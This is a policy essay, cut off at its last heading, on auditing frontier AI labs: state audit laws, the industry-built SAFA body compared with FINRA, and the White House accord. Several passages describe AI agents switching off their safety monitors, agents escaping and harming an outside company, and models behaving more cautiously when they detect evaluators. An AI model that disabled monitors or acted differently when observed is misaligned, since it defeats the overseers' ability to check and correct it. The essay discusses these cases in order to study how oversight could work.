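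The penalties are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the Act covers, and a much smaller share for the leading labs. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, and nobody gets the power to delay a release. A bad report might cost a lab more than the fine. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns companies that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to review how legal privilege applies to the audit. The prospect of a lawsuit probably gives the audit more force than the fines do, but it also gives labs a reason to prefer auditors who word their findings gently.

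Large developers also share the state's costs of administering the Act. Supporters of government backing want this kind of levy, but here it funds the state agency, not the auditors, who still depend on their clients.

### California and the approval of auditors

SB 813 became law on 9 September. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which gives the state's Government Operations Agency until the start of 2028 to write the criteria for becoming an IVO. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant is independent of the companies it assesses and has enough technical experts. An IVO may accept market-rate fees from those companies as long as the fees don't depend on the result.

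The agency must also draw up procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its status, taking account of departures from appropriate standards, misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor records, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. This list differs from what Hadfield has in mind because it covers how an IVO behaves and doesn't directly mention whether the systems it approved later caused harm. A disaster could count as evidence of incompetence, but an IVO that keeps good records and consistently makes poor judgements might keep its status for a long time.

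Hadfield's first step, in which government sets an outcome, has largely disappeared. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed an earlier version that gave a new state commission the central role and allowed audits against an "advanced safety standard" as well as audits of legal compliance. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and the instruction to develop state standards, and clarified that no company has to hire an IVO. BSA, a trade group for software companies, welcomed these changes but still called a state framework for IVOs premature. Under the final law, the agency consults working groups to identify standards, and the groups must include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

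**Does an audit protect a developer in court?** According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early draft of the bill would have had the attorney general approve private certifiers for three years at a time. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the person suing would have had to rebut that presumption.

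The law as signed contains no such presumption. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, a company's audit under one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can tell a jury about its audit, and the injured person can reply that the auditor missed the fault or that the developer ignored the auditor's advice. Failing to meet one of the standards doesn't by itself make a company liable.

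This is a serious change to Fathom's bargain, because legal certainty was one of the main reasons to opt in. A lab might still want an IVO's approval for its reputation or insurance, but those benefits are less attractive, and a lab with something to hide can do without them. But the early draft would have created a market in which the most lenient certifier sold the cheapest legal protection. Given how little anyone knows yet about auditing frontier models, the legislature was probably right to drop that protection.

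Under AB 1405, signed on the same day, auditors will have to join a public register from 2029 if they want to offer or conduct audits of the controls an AI company needs to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out the conditions. An auditor must describe its procedures and the standards it applies, keep its records for ten years, and refuse to audit its own work. It can't staff an audit with anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. It must disclose in its report any material gaps in the evidence or access it had, which would make it harder to pass off a superficial audit as a thorough one. Members of the public can report misconduct to the agency, which can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct the problem.

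Registration doesn't prove that an auditor is skilled, and the state has to publish a notice that it isn't an endorsement. One independence rule is also weaker in the final bill than in an earlier version, which barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The ban now applies only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply to the lab days later. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules on independence and reporting instead, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. That should make it easier for the big accounting firms to enter the market, whether or not they know much about frontier models.

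### Disclosure laws, and Europe's outside evaluators

The auditors on California's register may have few frontier labs as clients, because the state's main frontier law doesn't require an audit. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but relies on them to describe their own compliance. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act does much the same. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules under it. The act applies above the same 10²⁶ threshold, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

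New York's bill, as introduced, would have made large developers hire outside auditors and report to the attorney general every year, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California's AI policy working group also recommended third-party audits. Neither legislature kept the idea, but Illinois later passed an audit requirement.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) asks for outsiders to test the models, whereas Illinois requires a check on a company's compliance and leaves most model testing to the company's framework. Signing the code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company can show in some other way that it meets the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Commission's powers to enforce the Act took effect in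 August 2026. It can request information, get access to models and order recalls, which would hurt a lab far more than a fine in Illinois.

Two exemptions weaken the duty to use outside evaluators. A signatory is exempt if its model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies, or if it can't appoint a qualified evaluator, according to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. The first exemption depends partly on comparable benchmark scores, but models with similar scores may have very different safeguards. A company could claim the second without searching very hard. The *Position Statement* from interface, a European think tank, recommends allowing the second exemption only after a four-week search. It also recommends that the EU's AI Office accredit evaluators, partly so that companies feel safe sharing confidential information with them.

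### Federal bills

A federal law could combine the duty in Illinois with the approval of auditors in California. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released in June, comes close to this. According to Fathom, CAISI would set the safety outcomes and license IVOs, which would oversee frontier models continuously for catastrophic risk. An IVO that found a model out of compliance, or an imminent threat, would notify the US attorney general and the attorneys general of states that had opted in. Depending on the violation, the attorneys general could ask a court for penalties or an order to stop.

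This means no one can stop the lab before it has had a hearing, which should reduce the risk of political abuse. It also means the IVO's finding has no effect unless an attorney general acts on it. State attorneys general could still sue if the federal attorney general were reluctant to sue a favoured company. Fathom considers the draft stronger than OpenAI's proposal and weaker than Anthropic's.

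The FRONTIER Act would also require audits. Other bipartisan proposals include incident reporting, evaluations before release, and ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems. None had become law when Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, reviewed them after the White House accord. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the new members arrive in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

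If a federal rule or guidance document requires audits and incident reports at least roughly as strict as Illinois's own, the state can designate it, and a lab can then comply with Illinois law by following the federal version. A lab that chose this route and broke the federal rule would also violate Illinois law. SAFA membership alone wouldn't qualify, since the designated requirement has to be federal. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three states' nearly identical framework as the basis for a national standard in practice, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism".

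### What the auditors will audit against

The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, this refers to a large body of settled rules, but frontier AI has nothing comparable. The Transparency Coalition, which advised legislators on several of these laws, says the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one that the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023 and that is under revision. CDT adds that it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to, and that there is little agreement about which risks matter most. Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same lab and reach opposite conclusions, and it would be hard to show that either had broken the law.

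*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends leaving some of this open. It argues that rules written too early may entrench bad policies, while waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to avoid this by making companies disclose evidence that government can check and use in later laws. Two of the report's writers have a stake in the outcome, because one has since joined Anthropic and the other works at Transluce, which assesses models.

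Singer and colleagues consider it unsettled which companies the rules should cover, how officials should sort through incident reports, and how detailed a safety framework has to be. The level of detail required will largely determine how useful an audit in Illinois is. They also conclude that California must strengthen its supply of evaluators and prepare for AI possibly taking over AI research. If that happened, a yearly audit might describe models that the lab had stopped using months earlier.

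The dates don't fit together well either. The first Illinois audits can begin on 1 January 2028, which is also the deadline for California's IVO criteria and a year before California's register becomes compulsory. Labs will therefore have to choose their first auditors before either state has much experience judging them. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit beforehand, which would at least give the auditors some practice.

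Neither Illinois nor California gives an auditing firm a safe harbour if a lab sues it over what it disclosed, and in Illinois the lab can impose the confidentiality terms it would sue under. Illinois does protect the lab's own safety staff when they report dangers, and California protects an auditing firm's employees when they report that the firm has broken the rules.

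## The case for the labs building the body themselves

Labs can move faster than legislators. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly hope to launch SAFA by early 2027, while the first audits under Illinois law are more than a year away and Congress has not passed a federal requirement. Once SAFA is running, a later law could give it the powers it lacks. This argument is reasonable, but the labs have modelled SAFA on FINRA, the American brokers' regulator, and most of what makes FINRA effective comes from the government.

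### From private talks to a plan

An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC on 15 September that the company had been in discussions with Anthropic and Google since July, when Hassabis proposed a standards body with federal oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports a similar account from Lehane, who said the work had started several weeks earlier. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* cites unnamed sources who said the three labs were discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The essay therefore probably didn't prompt the talks.

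The labs had first hoped to create a framework with the government. According to The Information's account, relayed by 李 (2026) in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House considered a regulator run jointly by government and industry and drafted an executive order. The draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, spoke out against it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, similarly reports that the order didn't win enough support inside the Trump administration. The White House then told the three labs to agree on industry standards before the government got any further involved.

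If that is right, SAFA is more than an attempt to avoid a regulator. The labs asked for federal oversight, didn't get it, and are now doing roughly what the White House suggested. They would still gain from writing the rules before a regulator does.

On 24 September The Information reported that the labs would go ahead without government oversight. Everything specific about SAFA, including its name, launch date, functions and possible leaders, comes from that outlet's unnamed sources. OpenAI has said on the record only that it is working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Many later articles repeat The Information's story, so they add little evidence, and Stan notes that her own outlet has not verified it.

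As of 4 December 2026 there was no public sign that SAFA had launched, and the detailed reporting on it stops in late September. A launch before the end of the year now looks unlikely. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI are still interested in the subject, though, and on 30 November they separately repeated their calls for tighter guardrails (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*).

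### What SAFA would do

SAFA would do at least two of the four jobs of an audit body, setting standards and approving auditors. 李 lists its planned functions as supporting outside testing of models before release, writing rules for reporting safety and security incidents, working out how labs must carry out their existing voluntary promises, and certifying audit firms and individual auditors.

The work on past promises could be the most useful of these, because labs have been weakening those promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers a July report by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The institute found that the largest companies had weakened key commitments while their models grew more powerful. It gave Anthropic the best grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each.

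When a lab has weakened a promise, SAFA would have to decide which version counts, and the labs that had weakened theirs would help make that decision. Suppose the invented lab whose coding agents switch off their monitor had promised in 2024 to test the monitor every month, then changed this in 2026 to "regular" tests. Holding the lab to monthly tests would give SAFA a real requirement to enforce, while accepting "regular" tests would make the weaker promise permanent and make it look like an industry standard.

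The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members wanted it to add to the tests that CAISI already runs, but the two might duplicate each other's work because nobody had settled how to divide it. Membership was also undecided. The planners didn't expect the first round to include Meta or many developers of open-source models (which anyone can download and run). SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment, and those companies could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Stan adds that nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers, which is the most serious gap.

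The list of possible leaders seems intended to win the trust of both parties. It includes Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. ETV Bharat reports that the labs have approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, although according to 李 the labs had not formally contacted everyone on the list.

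The two people mentioned for scientific adviser have the expertise, but each would have a conflict of interest. Beth Barnes founded and runs METR, which SAFA might have to certify as an auditor. Paul Christiano advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Both could stay out of the relevant decisions or give up their other posts, but their conflicts show how few people know enough to do this job and have no connection to anyone it would affect.

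### Why the labs might be the right builders

The companies that build frontier models have much of the knowledge of how those models fail. An official writing a standard for internal agents might require every lab to have a monitor. An engineer who had watched agents disable a monitor would know which permissions let them do it, and would require a test of those permissions. Labs can also pay for the technical staff and computing power required for large-scale testing, which CAISI could hardly cover with its small budget.

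However, the need for expertise is a much weaker argument for putting the labs in charge than for involving them, which it strongly supports, because a lab can share its knowledge without controlling the organisation that uses it. For example, it could lend engineers for a year to a body whose board it doesn't appoint, or give evidence to a committee it has no vote on.

The argument from speed is better. Illinois left about 18 months between the governor's signature and the first possible audit, not counting the time the legislature took to agree on a text. A federal law passed in the summer of 2027 on the same timetable would produce its first audits around the start of 2029. Three companies can sign an agreement whenever they like, and could settle on a common form for incident reports, for example, while Congress was still holding hearings. Lehane makes a modest version of this argument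 when he calls something built voluntarily outside government "an immediate step". But the talks began in July and have produced no organisation in almost five months, so the labs haven't yet shown that they can move quickly.

Legislators would also find it easier to give legal backing to an organisation that already works than to create one from scratch. Its staff would have made their early mistakes and learned which tests are worth running, and legislators could then make membership compulsory. Hassabis designed his proposal to develop this way.

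SAFA's standards might gain some legal force without a new law. If SAFA wrote the first detailed set and most auditors adopted it, an Illinois court could well treat it as the "generally accepted" standards that state law requires auditors to follow. That would help auditors who currently have little guidance, but it would also mean that the labs had written much of the standards the state uses to judge them.

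The founders don't agree on what the later law should do. Amodei wants a federal agency that can, from its first day, block a release. Axios reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued for a US-led international forum, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies and use access to models and markets to make them comply. SAFA could be a step towards either. But if the founders support it for different ends, they may stop cooperating when Congress asks which one they want.

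The most persuasive argument is that an accident at one lab can hurt the others. A lab with excellent monitoring could still lose customers, or face harsh emergency legislation, because a competitor's agents attacked a hospital. American nuclear operators set up their own inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident for much the same reason. Every lab therefore has a selfish reason to want its rivals' safeguards to work, and it has engineers who can tell whether they do.

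Sharing incident reports is one way this could help. Suppose the agents at the invented lab find a new way to switch off their monitor. Today the lab might repair the fault quietly. If it had to tell SAFA within a few days, the other labs could look for the same weakness in their own systems before their agents found it. This would be useful even if no regulator punished anyone, and labs may be franker with an organisation that can't fine them.

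The shared interest has limits, though, because a lab can also profit from a rival's accident by taking its customers. The labs' common interest is in avoiding accidents that the public hears about, which gives them a reason both to repair faults and to keep reports of those faults private. It hasn't been reported whether anyone outside SAFA would see its incident reports, which is worth finding out before praising them.

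### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private nonprofit that oversees more than 3,000 firms and can put a company out of business. It took its present form in 2007, when the brokers' association merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated its members.

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934, as amended, requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join a registered association, which in practice means FINRA. FINRA writes the rules for its members but must file any changes with its federal supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC publishes the changes for comment and has to approve the important ones before they take effect, so an industry majority on a committee can't weaken a rule on its own.

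Imagine a broker that hides losses from its clients. A FINRA examiner asks for its emails and trading records, and the broker has to hand them over, because refusing is itself a violation that can lead to suspension. If the records show the deception, FINRA brings a case before a hearing panel. The panel can fine the firm, suspend or expel it, and ban the people responsible from the industry. The fines can be large: in 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. (Courts have recently questioned how much of this a private organisation may do before the SEC reviews it.)

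Expulsion from FINRA is a severe penalty because, under the law on membership, an expelled broker can't keep selling shares to the public under its own rules. If FINRA is too lenient, the SEC can punish a broker directly and can restrict or remove FINRA's powers.

FINRA's history gives some support to building first and adding legal force later. Its predecessor grew out of a voluntary group of investment bankers, to which Congress offered legal status in the Maloney Act of 1938. Joining was optional until Congress made it compulsory in 1983. But even the voluntary system depended on the 1938 law, which allowed the association to forbid its members to give outsiders the trade discounts they gave each other. A broker that stayed out therefore paid more on every deal with a member. Without permission from Congress, competitors who agreed to such a rule would have risked prosecution under competition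 law. SAFA has no such permission and no reported equivalent of the discount.

### SAFA's reported powers beside FINRA's

| Power | FINRA | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory by law for nearly every firm that sells securities to the public | Undecided; no law requires it |
| Making rules | FINRA writes them and the SEC approves the important ones | SAFA would write them, with no government approval |
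| Getting records | Members must supply records and testimony | Not described; presumably by contract |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion, bans on individuals | Not described |
| Effect of expulsion | The firm can't go on selling securities to the public | The lab could go on selling its models |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then a federal court | Not described |
| Funding | The industry | Not described; Hassabis expected mostly industry money for his version |

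Funding is the only row where the two clearly match, and even there the details are missing. Like FINRA, SAFA would depend on the companies it oversees, but it would have none of the public powers that compensate for that dependence. Calling it a FINRA for AI is therefore misleading, at least until its founders announce something more. The name fits Hassabis's July proposal, which kept the federal overseer, much better.

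An expelled lab could carry on much as before, and expelling it would hurt SAFA more than losing a member hurts FINRA. If SAFA's three founders paid equal shares, expelling one would cost it a third of its budget, whereas one broker's fees are a tiny part of FINRA's income.

Contracts could close part of this gap. Each lab could place a large sum with a trustee and agree to forfeit it if an independent panel found a serious violation. Big customers could refuse to buy models from labs that SAFA had not approved, which would give expulsion some of the force it has in finance. The labs could also agree that no lab may leave SAFA for five years. None of this needs Congress, although some of it would need careful legal advice on competition. SAFA would deserve to be taken much more seriously if its founders announced terms like these, rather than just a board and a set of principles.

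FINRA is also an odd model for certifying auditors, one of SAFA's main functions, because it examines brokers but doesn't certify their auditors. A closer model would be the PCAOB, which oversees auditors. Congress created it in 2002 to replace the accounting profession's own system of oversight, which had failed to prevent the fraud at Enron. A private body that certifies auditors on behalf of the companies they audit looks more like that earlier system.

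### What the Frontier Model Forum has done

The labs already have an industry body for frontier safety, the Frontier Model Forum. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced it in July 2023, giving much the same reasons as they now give for SAFA. *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (Campus Technology, 2023) quotes an OpenAI vice president as saying that the work was urgent and that the Forum was "well positioned to act quickly".

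The Forum aimed to advance safety research, identify and promote best practices, and share knowledge with governments, academics and others. According to Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group*, members had to develop and deploy frontier models, as the Forum defined them, show a strong commitment to safety, and be willing to contribute to joint projects. The member companies therefore decided who was on the frontier and whose commitment was strong enough. Some observers also suspected a political purpose. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be*, described the Forum as possibly the first true AI lobby.

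The Forum has since done some useful work. Its founders and several philanthropic donors set up a fund of more than $10 million for safety research by outsiders. The Forum has published technical reports on subjects such as testing for biological risks, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, so rivals will cooperate when an organisation asks fairly little of them.

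However, the Forum was never set up to check its members, and it isn't known to have audited or punished one. The Future of Life Institute's findings suggest that membership didn't stop companies from weakening their promises. The Forum's supporters could fairly reply that a research and information group shouldn't be criticised for failing to act as a regulator. But in more than three years the Forum has grown in membership and output without acquiring any power over the companies that fund it. That is evidence against one hope for SAFA, that a voluntary body will gradually become stricter.

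Three of the Forum's four founders are now planning another organisation, SAFA, which suggests that they don't think the Forum is enough. 李 describes SAFA as more forceful than the Forum, with a possible direct role in testing. But someone who had worked with the Forum was sceptical, and pointed out that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry about a risk by founding a new institution. The best answer to that criticism would be to give SAFA a power the Forum lacks, such as a binding right to see members' records.

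### Other groups with overlapping plans

A new alliance also plans to do work very close to one of SAFA's functions. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the alliance, which has more than 120 members, including Visa and BlackRock, formed in July after OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape. It plans a confidential channel for reporting security incidents, misbehaving agents and near misses. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined by early August. Many of the members presumably buy AI rather than build it, so they would have less reason to keep a lab's failures quiet, but they also couldn't report what happens inside a lab.

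OpenAI supports a separate standards effort called Appia. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that it will help create a common technical language so that national and international institutions can trust each other's work. In November OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the Paris call, whose signatories agreed to develop and follow common technical standards. BetaKit reports that Google did not sign. So even SAFA's three founders don't all belong to the same efforts. A lab that dislikes one group's standard may be able to say truthfully that it follows another's.

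The White House accord overlaps with SAFA most directly. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, according to Business Standard's *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026). They include Meta, even though Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products' safety. The accord therefore has a wider membership than SAFA is likely to start with, and it has at least some government attention.

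It also has earlier deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January. SAFA almost certainly won't be certifying auditors by then, so its founders will choose their first auditors without it. When SAFA begins certifying, it will have to decide whether to approve firms its members already employ, and a refusal would embarrass the companies that fund it.

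## The case for voluntary standards first

Under the dates agreed on 3 December, the companies that signed the White House accord will hire auditors a month before they have to settle minimum standards for their own controls. People who would start with voluntary standards think a new field has to begin roughly this way, though the order looks careless to those who want a law now. Nobody yet knows how to audit a frontier lab well, so supporters of voluntary standards want companies and auditors to try several methods, and legislators to wait to see which ones work. This is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but a weaker one against requiring labs to have audits at all.

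### The immaturity of evaluation science

Krywko reports that there is no standard for what a rigorous audit of a frontier model involves. One difficulty is that a model's behaviour can change with the test. In August, researchers at Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but when the user appeared to work at an AI lab, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer and more critically. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones don't, which makes the effect harder for an auditor to spot. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, admits that the field doesn't really know how to solve this.

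Experts also disagree about the remedy, so a legislator who had to choose one today would be guessing. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is watching. Steinhardt isn't convinced by random sampling, because it doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems.

Writing the wrong test into law could do real damage. Take the invented lab whose coding agents switch off their monitor, and suppose a statute let the lab keep using them if they completed 200 test runs without switching it off. Agents that switch off the monitor in 1% of runs would pass about 13% of the time, and a lab that could repeat the test would probably pass within a dozen attempts. If the lab then legally used the agents for 10,000 tasks a day, they would switch off the monitor about 100 times a day.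 Evaluators who noticed the flaw could correct a voluntary protocol within weeks, but correcting the statute would take a new bill, and labs that had learned to pass the old test might lobby against it.

States have already written a provisional threshold into law. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials intended the figure as a placeholder until they could define something better. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California, New York and Illinois all use the same figure to help decide which developers their laws cover. A model trained more efficiently could fall below the threshold and be just as dangerous.

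Auditors are also scarce. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it lacks. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements*, part of a Biden-era Commerce Department report, cites one AI company's warning that private labs employ so much of the talent that less is left for independent evaluation. Bramwell's (2026) column for accountants, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, says the Illinois law describes a profession that does not exist. If audits become a legal duty before the profession exists, the firms quickest to sell them will shape its practices, and they may not be the best firms.

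However, most of this argument concerns what the standards should contain. Legislators could require labs to hire auditors, show them internal records and publish the results, while leaving the methods to a body that revises them every year. Illinois has done some of this by referring to "generally accepted" standards instead of listing tests. National Law Review suggests that a duty to have effective controls and independent testing "may age considerably better" than rules about how to build a model. The immaturity of the science is a better reason to do as Hassabis proposes and delay heavy consequences, such as blocking a release over a single test result, until the tests have proved reliable.

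### Who wants to wait, and why

The Trump administration's reasons for favouring voluntary standards have more to do with China than with the quality of the tests. Trump has said "Whoever wins AI wins", and Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord as an attempt to strengthen safeguards without slowing development. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball takes the accord to mean that the United States will stick to self-regulation. The declaration from this year's international AI summit in New Delhi stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", which MeriTalk sees as matching the administration's position.

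MeriTalk also reports that Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, favours regulating AI sector by sector. That makes sense for a medical chatbot or a trading system, which health and financial regulators understand better than a new AI agency would. It is less clear which regulator would be responsible for a lab's internal coding agents.

Mark Zuckerberg has a more developed argument, in which each company answers for its own products. In a 15 September post quoted in Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he wrote that it is up to each lab to train its models at a safe pace, and that each has an incentive to do so. CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* describes two incentives. The first is competition, since he expects customers to come to tell models apart mainly by trust and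 alignment, so that a lab that neglects alignment will fall behind. The second is legal liability for harm.

Zuckerberg cites Meta's Muse agent, which the company delayed for several months to make it more secure, without asking anyone else to do the same. He also says Meta already uses independent evaluators in several areas, and that "other labs can just do this too". Jensen Huang of Nvidia is less interested in delays of any kind. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, quotes him as saying AI companies should "run as fast as they can".

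Competition works best on faults that customers notice. A company whose AI agent deletes its files will probably find another supplier, but it may never learn that the supplier's internal agents switch off their monitor. Many of the worst harms would also fall on people who never chose the product. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face, which had not asked them to do any work.

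Liability protects outsiders, but only after the harm, and only up to what the company can pay. A few weeks before Zuckerberg's post, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle lawsuits in which US states alleged that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Liability can be expensive enough to get a company's attention, but this settlement came when Instagram was almost 16 years old, and that would be a long time to wait for a correction in AI.

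Miles Brundage of AVERI thinks buyers and insurers could get audits started earlier. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, he suggests that large enterprises could refuse to buy a model for critical work unless it had been independently audited. Business-interruption insurers could ask for an evaluation before covering a company that relies heavily on AI, and insurers that deal directly with the labs could ask for audits too, as could investors before funding a lab. Brundage says "insurance moves fast", though AVERI still wants compulsory audits.

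A small market of this kind already exists. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI agents and has written a standard for them. The offering combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's security controls, with quarterly technical tests of the company's AI agents, whereas Illinois will require only one audit a year. AIUC is one of AVERI's funders, so it has an interest in Brundage being right about insurance.

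This offering is for companies that want to reassure their customers about an agent. These companies presumably care most about leaked data and costly mistakes. They have much less reason to pay to test whether an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the market serving them could grow quite large without anyone running that test.

### The White House accord

The one-page accord is the main voluntary scheme in the United States. Six executives signed it with Trump on 29 September: Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the same White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

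Each signatory agreed to set up four layers of control. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October. On 3 December the task force met the companies to set dates. The table combines the accord's wording with the White House statement on that meeting, which CNA (2026) quotes.

| Layer | What each company agreed to | What the accord leaves open | Date set on 3 December |
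|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; ensure that models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | How well the controls have to work | Announce a process for putting alignment controls in place by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
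| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | The team's powers | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Have an independent outsider assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | Who qualifies, what counts as independent, how to test, what to report and whether to publish it | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
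| Independent board committee | Oversee the controls, receive both sets of reports and ensure that the company fixes problems | How the committee works and what it must do about a serious finding | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

Trump calls the accord "morally binding". National Law Review points out that it has no legal force, penalties, supervising agency or government certification. The companies also don't have to publish their audit reports, so the public may have to take their word for the results.

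Even so, under the accord an auditor would check whether the invented lab's monitor works, which might not happen in the Illinois audit. But the lab would decide what "as intended" means. If its board committee heard that the agents had switched off the monitor in six of 200 runs and decided that 3% was tolerable, people outside the company might never find out, and would have no way to object if they did.

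Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman who represents part of Silicon Valley, objected on 2 October that the pledge had no penalties and no timeline. The December dates now provide a timeline, but Semafor, a news site quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), still describes the accord as nonbinding. The commitment on board review is the weakest, because the companies only "aim" to hold that meeting. The meeting is due by the same day as the minimum standards, so the first review may show little beyond whether the right documents exist.

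Khanna also claims that Zuckerberg drafted and circulated the pledge. The wording at least fits Zuckerberg's views. The pledge opens with the statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026), and Zuckerberg had written much the same two weeks earlier. He has since called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards, which goes somewhat further than his September post.

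The accord ends by allowing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. This sentence makes it possible to defend the accord as voluntary standards *first*, and National Law Review calls it perhaps the most interesting one in the document. But the sentence doesn't specify what would have to happen before Congress acted. A serious version of the policy would include a trigger. For example, Congress could legislate if any signatory had no auditor by March, or if an auditor reported that a lab had refused it access. Without a trigger, the voluntary stage can last as long as the companies and the White House want.

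Learning by experiment also requires someone to see the results, and the administration's record on openness is not encouraging. In August it met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion over how it would regulate frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy. If the audits under the accord are secret too, Congress won't know in two years which methods worked.

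### The auditors' complaint

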